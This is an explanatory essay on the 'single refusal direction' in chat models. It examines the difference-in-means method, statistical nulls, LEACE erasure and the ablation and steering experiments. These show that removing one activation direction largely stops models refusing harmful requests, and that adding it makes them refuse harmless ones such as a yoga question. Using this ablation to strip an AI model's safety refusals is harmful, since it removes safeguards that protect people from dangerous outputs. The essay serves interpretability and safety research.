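# Does the difference-in-means method create the single refusal direction?

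## What a refusal direction is, and three claims made about it

Developers train chat models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a bomb. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that makes refusals more frequent when strengthened and rarer when removed. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported one such direction for each chat model they studied. They found it by subtracting the model's average activity on one group of prompts from its average activity on another. Because this subtraction gives one vector for any model and any two groups of prompts, it is unclear what getting a single vector shows about the model.

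The researchers learned something, because they tested the vector by adding it to the model's activity and by removing it. But the tests support some readings of "single" much better than others, and people who speak of "the refusal direction" often don't say which one they mean.

### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and pass them through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector is the residual stream, and the values it takes at a given layer and token are the activations. If $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the activation at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out the token positions,

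$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}).$$

Attn stands for attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

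Both steps in the formula are additions, so a late layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers added. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also add to this sum.

A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ onto a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Many researchers who study the internals of trained networks suppose that models represent concepts as directions, so that a larger projection means more of the concept. Arditi and colleagues list truth, humour and sentiment among the concepts others have studied this way.

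To compare two vectors, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always score close to 0. A score of 0.5 is therefore much higher than expected by chance, but the two directions still differ substantially.

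### Subtracting averages, and intervening with the result

The method starts from a contrast set, two groups of prompts that someone has chosen to differ in one respect. For refusal the groups are usually harmful requests and harmless ones. Researchers run the model on every prompt, record the activation at one chosen place, average within each group and subtract. With $H$ for the harmful prompts and $B$ for the harmless ones, the difference-in-means is

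$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}\mathbf{x}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}\mathbf{x}(p),$$

and dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its own length gives the direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Nothing in the recipe is special to refusal. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the same formula for any two datasets of which one shows a concept and the other does not.

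As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (2, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing that difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The calculation does not use the model's refusals. Researchers group prompts by what people ask for, regardless of how the model answers, and name the vector afterwards for what happens when they intervene with it. By contrast, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) averages over outputs that exhibit a concept and outputs that lack it. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional description and accept that the vector may instead represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has an easy name.

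The calculation yields many candidate directions, one for each layer and token position where researchers record activations. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on prompts set aside for the purpose and kept the most effective one. Getting a single direction is therefore a result of the method rather than a fact about the model, because the subtraction gives one vector at each layer and token position, and the selection keeps only one of those vectors.

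There are two ways of intervening. Addition, or steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

In the example, the harmful activation (4, 7) has a projection of 8 on the direction. Ablation changes it to (−0.8, 0.6), which has a projection of 0. Adding the full difference to the harmless activation (2, 3) moves it to (5, 7), among the harmful ones.

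Ablation tests whether the model can still refuse without the direction, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues conclude from both tests that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, and that it mediates refusal, meaning that a harmful prompt affects the reply through it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, add and ablate directions with the same formulas, but only to test their "representational relevance", and they say explicitly that they do not claim to have established mediation.

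### Output, control and kind

Arditi and colleagues claim that in each chat model, erasing one direction from the residual stream keeps the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the same direction makes it refuse harmless ones.

A reader can take three claims from this. The output claim is that the method returns one vector, which is true by arithmetic. The control claim is that one vector can be used to raise and lower refusal, and testing it requires interventions on the model. The kind claim is that refusal is one thing inside the model, so that refusals behave alike because of something they share beyond the name. Supporting this claim requires some reason to think that whatever the interventions affect is common to all refusals.

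An early attempt at a refusal vector met the output claim but not the control claim. In 2023, Nina Panickssery and colleagues contrasted multiple-choice answers to extract a vector, which the calculation always produces. Arditi and colleagues report that steering with this vector changed refusal when the model had to pick an option, but was not effective when the model wrote a long answer.

Later work suggests two ways this can happen. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a concept can be present in the activations even though the direction that separates the two groups does not line up with the step that turns activations into output tokens. Steering along that direction then fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that averaging can also cause the failure. If half of the individual differences point north and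 half point east, their average points north-east, which matches none of them. The study found that steering works better the more closely the individual differences agree with their average.

The control claim can also hold while the kind claim fails. A house's main switch turns off the lamps and the oven together, even though they are different kinds of appliance. Joad and colleagues report something similar for refusal. They computed separate directions from 11 groups of prompts and found that the directions differ, but that adding any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. The same could be true if the vector stands for harm. Ablating it would then remove what leads the model to refuse dangerous requests, but might not affect refusals on other grounds.

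"Single" is also ambiguous because it can mean that one vector is enough or that only one vector would work. The control claim is that one vector is enough, so a second, quite different vector might work as well. The word "the" in "the refusal direction" implies uniqueness, which the control claim does not establish. Arditi and colleagues call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

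*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 blog post that previewed the paper, sets out the bolder hypothesis that guided the work. It proposes that many different harmful prompts all give rise to one intermediate "should refuse" feature, a bottleneck on the way to refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should induce refusal. Both predictions concern control, and they would also come true if the feature were a shared switch or a representation of harm upstream of the decision. The post counts its results as evidence for the bottleneck, which is fair, since they could have gone against it. It also declines to make any claim about what the directions represent.

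If the direction failed to control refusal, that would not refute the kind claim either. A model could represent refusal as one thing but encode it nonlinearly, in which case a single vector might never capture it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes concepts like this, for which steering with a mean difference fails but a nonlinear method might still succeed.

### A category with a boundary drawn by policy

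Refusal is a hard case for the kind claim because company policy determines what counts as refusal, and because that policy covers very different grounds for declining. A developer writes down what its model should decline, trains the model to follow that policy, and later changes the policy. In February 2025 the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, required them to follow instructions except in categories that call for "refusal or extra caution". By October OpenAI had changed the wording to "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion is an answer that serves the user's need without the harmful details. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats being "helpful and safe" as a matter of value-laden decisions and the limits on content as open to debate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own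 "current list of hard constraints".

A model may decline a request because the answer could hurt someone, because the user wants a picture and the model produces only text, because the user asks it to fix a program without pasting the code, or because the question calls for a doctor or a lawyer. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories under the two headings in their title. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive, since a request for a graphic image, sent to a model that cannot draw, belongs under both headings. One category covers refusals that happen only because the developer of a particular product has forbidden the request. They could not generate examples for it, because any instruction might fall under it. Their formal definition counts a reply as a refusal if enough human annotators agree that it is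 one.

Models also differ in which requests they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The share of prompts a model complied with, fully or partly, ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. Across the models, the non-compliance rate was 95% for requests about violent crimes and 47% for requests for specialised advice. Of the replies that did not comply, 70% cited ethics, 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% cited a lack of ability and 23% gave no reason. Few replies cited a lack of ability because the prompts were all chosen to be harmful. These are the reasons stated in the replies, and they may have little to do with what happens in the activations.

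The kind claim could still be true. Models are trained to do the same thing in all these cases, often in the same few stock phrases, and a model might well learn one mechanism for declining and use it whatever the reason. But a contrast set of harmful and harmless requests mainly samples refusals based on danger. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes the 2024 result as one about refusal of harmful content, and treats the existence of category-specific refusal directions as already established by earlier work. A vector computed from harmful prompts could control every refusal of a dangerous request without controlling whether the model declines a question because it lacks information. The kind claim would then be false of refusal as developers use the word, even if it were true of refusals based on danger.

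## What subtracting two averages guarantees

Of the three claims, only the output claim needs no experiment.

### Two averages, one difference

Take any collection of prompts and give each one the label 1 or 0, using both labels at least once. The activations with label 1 have exactly one average, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$, and the activations with label 0 have exactly one average, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$. So the vector

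$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$$

exists, and there is only one of it. Unless the two averages coincide exactly, it has one direction. The proof makes no use of how the model works or what the labels mean. Someone who split prompts by whether they contain an even number of letters would get one direction too.

The same vector comes out of a search for the direction that sets the two averages furthest apart. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network for particle physics, describes difference-in-means as the direction $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ with the highest value of

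$$J(\boldsymbol{\xi}) = \frac{(\boldsymbol{\xi}\cdot\mathbf{r})^2}{\boldsymbol{\xi}\cdot\boldsymbol{\xi}}.$$

The gap between the two averages is largest along their difference, $\mathbf{r}$, and zero along every direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Two points differ along one line, however many dimensions the space has.

In the best case, subtracting the two averages gives the direction the researcher wanted. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes an idealised setting in which the same shift turns every negative example into its positive counterpart. Every individual difference then equals that shift, and so does their average. If the differences scatter randomly around a shared shift, averaging reduces the scatter. But averaging returns a vector even when the prompts have no shift in common.

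### What averaging does to a mixture

Suppose the harmful prompts fall into $K$ subtypes, such as requests about weapons, fraud and harassment. Subtype $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the harmful prompts, and its average activation differs from the harmless average by a shift $\mathbf{s}_k$. The difference-in-means is then

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbf{s}_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

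a weighted average of the subtype shifts. The weights describe the contrast set, so whoever assembles the prompts chooses them, knowingly or not. Arditi and colleagues drew their 128 harmful training prompts from four existing benchmarks, and the topics that happened to fill those benchmarks set the weights.

If the harmless average is zero and three equally common subtypes have the shifts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the difference-in-means is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its cosine with each shift is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, which is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. The pooled direction therefore resembles all three subtypes' shifts, even though those shifts are at right angles and share no common direction.

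Ablating the pooled direction turns the shift (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has two thirds of the original squared length. The same fraction remains for the other two shifts. But the three remainders add up to zero, so the harmful average now equals the harmless one. A researcher who checked only the pooled averages would conclude that the difference was gone.

If the $K$ subtypes are equal and perpendicular, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{K}$ and ablation leaves $1 - 1/K$ of each squared length. Joad and colleagues compared 11 refusal categories. If those were 11 such subtypes, the cosine would be 0.30 and 91% of each squared length would remain. But real shifts need not be perpendicular and may share a large common part.

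Unequal weights pull the pooled direction toward the most common subtype. If 80% of the harmful prompts come from one of the three subtypes and 10% from each of the others, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the common subtype's shift and 0.12 with each rare one. Ablating it removes nearly all of the common shift but leaves about 98% of the squared length of each rare shift. Two equally common subtypes with opposite shifts cancel, giving a difference of zero however far each lies from the harmless prompts. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* warns that the responses of individual pairs can likewise be large and still cancel in the mean.

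A researcher cannot tell from the vector alone whether any of this has happened. A single population of harmful prompts, all shifted by (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), would give the same $\mathbf{r}$ as the three perpendicular subtypes. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to look at how the activations spread around their average.

Some studies have done so for other concepts. *MAST* (2026) sorts activations from models that process both images and text into clusters, then compares each cluster's steering direction with the overall mean direction. One cluster from a counting task had a cosine of only 0.063 with the overall direction. Another, from a task about spatial relations, had a cosine of −0.106, so steering along the overall direction pushes it slightly the wrong way. For corrigibility (accepting correction), *Curveball Steering* (2026) compares the mean difference with the displacements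 that suit individual inputs. The cosines bunch around several separate values. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed directions for moral content from three datasets. The direction from a set of fables had a cosine of 0.53 with the pooled direction, and the one from a set of everyday moral judgements had 0.36. Mixtures are evidently common enough that researchers should check for one before naming a pooled vector.

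### Vectors from meaningless labels

Suppose activations have 4,096 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, and a researcher assigns 128 prompts to each side at random. There is nothing to find. The average of 128 activations still has a variance of 1/128 in every entry, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/64. Summing over the entries gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2 = 4096\left(\frac{1}{128}+\frac{1}{128}\right) = 64,$$

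so the vector has a length of about 8. When a true difference $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ exists, the expected squared length is $\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert^2 + 64$. A measured length therefore means little until one subtracts the part that noise alone would produce.

Plots can mislead in the same way. If the researcher projects the 256 prompts onto this meaningless direction, the averages of the two groups are exactly $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$ apart, or about 8, while the standard deviation within each group is about 1. The plot therefore shows two humps with a wide gap between them. The gap disappears on new prompts with new random labels. It appeared in the first plot because the researcher used the same activations to build and test the direction, which can always produce such a gap when there are 4,096 dimensions and only 256 prompts.

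The cosine between two such vectors from independent sets of prompts averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. This is the usual baseline for judging whether two directions are more similar than chance would explain. It assumes that activations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

### Why the null has to match the activations

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that one entry of the residual stream holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest entry in OLMo-3 holds 1.4%. The averages are noisiest where the activations vary most, so two meaningless difference vectors from Qwen will both be dominated by the same entry and will resemble each other.

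A covariance-matched null takes this into account. The researcher measures the covariance of the real activations, draws random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance, and computes the cosine of interest for those vectors. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments* reports that 95% of these random cosines fall below 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson observed a cosine of 0.90 between the directions for two moral contrasts in Qwen, which is below the 0.995 threshold and so is no evidence that the two directions have anything in common.

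A quantity called the participation ratio summarises the unevenness. With $\lambda_i$ for the variances along the principal axes of the activations,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) equals the full number of dimensions when all the variances are equal, and falls towards 1 as one axis accounts for more of the variance. Two independent random vectors with this covariance typically have a cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ in magnitude. In four models, the PR was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the last token before the model's answer, where *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments* locates the refusal decision. Typical chance cosines there are about 0.26 to 0.34, around twenty times what they would be if all the variances were equal.

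The choice of null can change how strong a refusal result looks. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* compares a harmful-versus-harmless direction from OLMo-3 before its chat training with the refusal direction after it. Their cosine is 0.155, about thirteen times the isotropic chance level of 0.012 but only about twice the covariance-matched threshold of 0.070, the level unrelated vectors can reach. The threshold is this low probably because the trained refusal direction lies where activations vary little, so random vectors with matched covariance seldom point along it. Each comparison therefore needs its own null.

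Researchers were already replacing isotropic baselines in 2024. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes the move from purely random perturbations to random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones, and also uses differences between pairs of such activations. But when one entry dominates, matched random vectors all resemble one another, so no real resemblance can stand out. Reblitz-Richardson addresses this by dividing each entry by its standard deviation first. Another option is to remove the dominant entries. The two methods gave opposite results in one test of whether refusal overlaps with moral content.

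Scrambling the real labels is a flawed way around these difficulties, because the resulting directions can still resemble the real one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used 128 pairs of examples in Qwen3-14B to compute a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They recomputed it 320 times, each time swapping the members of randomly chosen pairs. The cosines between the scrambled directions and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions, and a quarter of them exceeded 0.5.

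An idealised case, in which every pair differs by the same vector, shows why. Randomly swapping the two members of some pairs leaves a multiple of that vector, usually a small one and half the time a negative one. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the original direction or its exact opposite, so the cosine is always 1 or −1. More pairs would not help, because they tend to make the scrambled vector shorter without moving it off that line. With 128 pairs, its length is typically about 9% of the original, but comparing only directions ignores this difference.

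### One direction erases any two-way label

A theorem guarantees that ablating the difference-in-means direction makes harmful and harmless prompts look alike to linear methods, so this result is not a discovery about the model. The theorem comes from *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) and concerns linear predictors, which compute a score $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$ from an activation $\mathbf{x}$. Activations "linearly guard" a label if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the score. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual losses for training classifiers, are both convex. The theorem states that activations linearly guard a label exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

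One half of the proof is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average activation (Jensen's inequality):

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x},\,z)\,\big|\,z\big] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{W}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z],\,z\big).$$

If all classes have the same mean, the right-hand side uses the same score for every class, which is a constant guess, so no linear predictor can beat a constant one. Conversely, if the best constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, no small change to $\mathbf{W}$ can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{W}$ is zero. That slope is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

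Ablating the difference-in-means direction satisfies the condition. The two means differ by $\mathbf{r}$, and ablation turns this difference into $\mathbf{r} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{0}$, so removing one direction is always enough for a two-way label. Belrose and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Mean Projection, performs this same ablation and therefore has the guarantee.

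The number of directions needed to erase a label depends on how many classes it has, because the means of $k$ classes differ along at most $k-1$ dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model, by removing 17 dimensions. An older technique, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360 without fully erasing the tags. In the worked example above, the label "harmful or harmless" takes one direction to erase. If the researcher labels the same activations "harmless", "weapons", "fraud" or "harassment", it takes three, even though the model is the same. A random two-way label also takes one direction, so needing only one is not evidence for the kind claim.

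The guarantee also does not cover all information about harmfulness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) confirms that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-way label, after a rescaling that equalises the variances, but adds that a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal. Suppose all harmless prompts score 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are zero, yet a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscores a harmless one nine times in ten. Nonlinear methods can do better. After ablation in the three-subtype example, the harmful averages lie in a ring around the harmless one, and if the prompts cluster tightly around their averages, distance from the centre perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

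The theorem also applies only to the activations at one layer. Editing one layer changes what reaches the next, so Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers fitted separately to the unedited layers may fail when they all run together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Arditi and colleagues instead ablate the same direction throughout the network. The theorem does not predict how this affects refusal at other layers, so that has to be found by experiment.

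Erasers that meet the condition equally well can also do very different amounts of damage. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that meets the condition, and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser. Belrose and colleagues write that they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech if they had used only the cruder eraser. For a label with two values, that eraser amounts to ablating the difference-in-means direction. The excess damage may be much smaller when only one dimension is removed, but a change in behaviour after ablation can still come partly from the loss of other information along that direction.

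### Samples, new prompts and behaviour

A different sample of prompts may give a different vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if one group stays fixed and the other consists of $N$ random examples, the variance of the difference-in-means shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the true difference. In the isotropic example with 128 prompts a side, the vectors from two independent samples have a cosine of about 0.5 if the true difference has length 8, and 0.99 if it has length 80. For the refusal direction in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson estimated a reliability of 0.99 by repeatedly splitting a set of 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, so noise is a minor problem there. A reliable vector can still be a mixture, since new samples with the same subtype shares reproduce the same weighted average.

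If the subtypes' shares change, so does the vector. In the three-subtype example, changing the shares from 80%, 10% and 10% to 10%, 10% and 80% while keeping each subtype's shift the same gives a new vector whose cosine with the old one is 0.26. Any other difference between the groups also enters the average. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, which may differ from harmful benchmarks in length, style and topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) checks for such contamination directly by planting a known topic difference in the data and measuring how far the steering vector leans towards it.

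A vector that works at first can still fail on new prompts. Luo and colleagues tested steering against sycophancy on 1,024 factual claims that they had not used to build the vector. The gap between the model's scores for right and wrong answers moved as intended in Qwen3-14B but the wrong way in Gemma-3-27B, and the share of correct answers did not reliably improve in any of the three models tested. In another test on 64 facts, three of four measurements improved when the user was wrong and worsened when the user was right. The vector may have made the models disagree with users more without making them more truthful.

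Finally, the averages contain no information about what the later layers do with a direction. For a small addition of size $\alpha$, a score $s$ computed from the model's output changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\nabla s,$$

where $\nabla s$, the gradient, records how sensitive the score is to each entry of the activation. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is perpendicular to the gradient, a small addition has almost no effect, however far apart the two groups lie. Nor does a direction need to carry much variance to matter. The refusal direction in OLMo-3 is among the lowest-variance tenth of directions, and yet ablating it cut refusals from 25% to zero in Reblitz-Richardson's test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* did find that steering is more reliable on datasets where the two groups separate well along the difference-in-means.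 That is a tendency across datasets, and it leaves open what any one vector will do to refusals.

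## Experiments that add or remove the single direction

Subtraction alone cannot show that a vector affects refusal, so researchers test whether it controls refusal by editing a model's activations and reading its replies. Arditi and colleagues, who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran this test on 13 chat models that anyone can download. The models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and have from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Different companies trained them in different ways, so a result common to all 13 is unlikely to come from one company's procedure.

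### Choosing one candidate out of many

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used another 32 of each to choose among them. They kept all of these prompts out of the later tests. Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate, so a model with 32 layers and five recorded positions has 160 candidates.

Generating full replies for every candidate would take a long time, so the search used a quicker measure, computed from the first token of the reply. If $R$ is the set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, the score is

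$$s = \log\sum_{t\in R}p_t \;-\; \log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t.$$

A score of 0 means the model is as likely to open with a refusal token as not. If refusal tokens have 90% of the probability, the score is about 2.2.

Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on the harmful validation prompts. A candidate also had to raise the score on harmless prompts when added, and its ablation had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts mostly unchanged. They also excluded candidates very close to the model's output, because ablating those might only stop the model from producing particular words.

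The search is the second place where the method shapes the result, because it selects a vector for its effect on refusals, which the subtraction doesn't measure. The best of 160 candidates would be expected to have some effect on the validation prompts even if most of them do nothing useful. The separate test prompts matter because a candidate that scored best by luck on 32 prompts would do much worse on 100 new ones.

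### Refusals before and after

The harmful test requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories, including malware, fraud, disinformation and physical harm. Arditi and colleagues gave each reply two scores. The refusal score recorded whether the reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score recorded whether Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, classified the reply as safe.

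In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that the classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in the other 12 models.

After ablation, 1% of replies contained a refusal phrase and 15% were classified as safe, so at least 14% contained neither a refusal phrase nor content that the classifier labeled harmful. These replies may be unusually worded refusals, or they may be evasive, off-topic or incoherent, but a search for stock phrases would count all of them as successful ablations. The safety score has the opposite weakness, because it counts incoherent replies as safe. It also depends on the classifier's definition of harm, which may not match what the model's developer wanted the model to refuse. Neither score alone would establish that ablation had removed refusal and left the rest of the reply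 intact, but a large fall in both is hard to explain otherwise.

Arditi and colleagues added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Only the refusal score is informative here, because replies to harmless requests are nearly always safe. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 7B declines to list health benefits of yoga and warns that yoga can be dangerous.

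### Outcomes that the arithmetic left open

Subtracting the means did not guarantee these results. Adding or removing the vector could have had no effect, as happens when later layers don't respond to the direction that separates the two groups.

The direction could also have worked in only one of the two experiments. If a model had two separate routes to refusal, and either was enough, adding activity to one would cause refusals, but ablating it would not stop them because the other route would still work. If refusal instead required two conditions together, ablating one would stop refusals, but adding it to a harmless prompt would not start them. The selection rule favoured candidates that worked both ways but could not create them, so the search might have found none.

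Removing the vector could also stop refusals by damaging the model's general abilities, which would not show that the vector is a refusal direction. After removing the direction, Arditi and colleagues tested the models on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and the scores changed little in most models. Accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the topics that models refuse. Removing the direction therefore affects some answers that are not refusals, though the models remain broadly competent.

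The results also bear on the worry that the contrast set mixes several kinds of harm. In the earlier example with three perpendicular subtypes, ablating the pooled direction left two thirds of each subtype's squared shift in place. If refusal in Llama-3 8B worked like that, and depended smoothly on each shift, many refusals should have survived, but almost none did across ten categories. Either the categories' shifts have a large part in common, or partly reducing each shift is enough to bring the model below some threshold for refusing. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The tests also cover only refusals based on danger, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports noticeably different directions for refusals made for other reasons.

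### Necessary and sufficient, but not unique

Even if one direction passes both the ablation and addition tests, others might pass them too. The search would not reveal them, because it tests only differences between averages and keeps only the best candidate.

A small model can have many such directions. In this example, its activations have two entries. Harmless prompts produce (0, 0), harmful prompts produce (1, 1), and the model refuses whenever the entries add up to more than 1.5. The difference-in-means direction points along the diagonal. This direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, because ablating it moves harmful activations to (0, 0), where the model complies, and adding the full difference moves harmless activations to (1, 1), where the model refuses.

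The horizontal axis also passes both tests. Ablating it takes the harmful prompt to (0, 1), whose entries add up to only 1, so the model complies. Adding 2 along it takes the harmless prompt to (2, 0), and the model refuses. By symmetry, the vertical axis passes too, even though it is perpendicular to the horizontal axis, and so does every direction between the two. An experimenter who tested only the diagonal would not learn that these other directions also pass.

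This example relies on raising one entry to 2, but ordinary prompts never raise it above 1. Adding only 1 along either axis would not cause a refusal, so limiting edits to values that ordinary prompts produce would rule out both axes and keep the diagonal.

The number of prompts also limits how precisely small additions can identify a vector. Let $s_j$ be the refusal score on test prompt $j$ and $\mathbf{g}_j$ its gradient. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}$ instead of $\mathbf{r}$ changes the score by about

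$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g}_j + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}_j).$$

If $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to all the gradients, the extra term is zero for every prompt. A hundred prompts have at most 100 distinct gradients, so in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, $\mathbf{v}$ can be any vector in a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions. If $\mathbf{v}$ is also perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$ and has the same length, the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is only 0.71, but the approximation predicts that adding either vector has the same effect on all 100 prompts. The approximation can fail for large additions, and ablation needs a separate argument because it removes a different amount from each activation.

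Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this reasoning from a single score to all of a model's output scores. They argue that some changes to an activation have no first-order effect on any output, so adding them to a steering vector would not noticeably change the outputs. Their proof requires such changes to exist, which isn't guaranteed, because a model has many more output tokens than activation entries, and every entry could in principle affect some output. They estimate the number of such directions from how activations vary, which doesn't measure how outputs respond to changes in them.

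Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are suggestive at best. They tested five traits, including formality and sentiment but not refusal. For each trait, they computed one vector by difference-in-means and another by finding the direction in which the activations vary most. In two models, the cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts produced with either vector scored about the same for the trait. But two vectors with little effect would also produce similar texts, and comparing the steered texts with each other doesn't rule this out.

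A 2026 forum post on one Llama model reports that ablating a separate difference-in-means direction at each layer removes refusals about as well as ablating one shared direction everywhere. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work as finding infinite families of directions that can all mediate refusal. These findings are consistent with the claim that the single direction controls refusal, but the 2024 experiments give no reason to think it is the only direction that does.

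### What the winning direction might stand for

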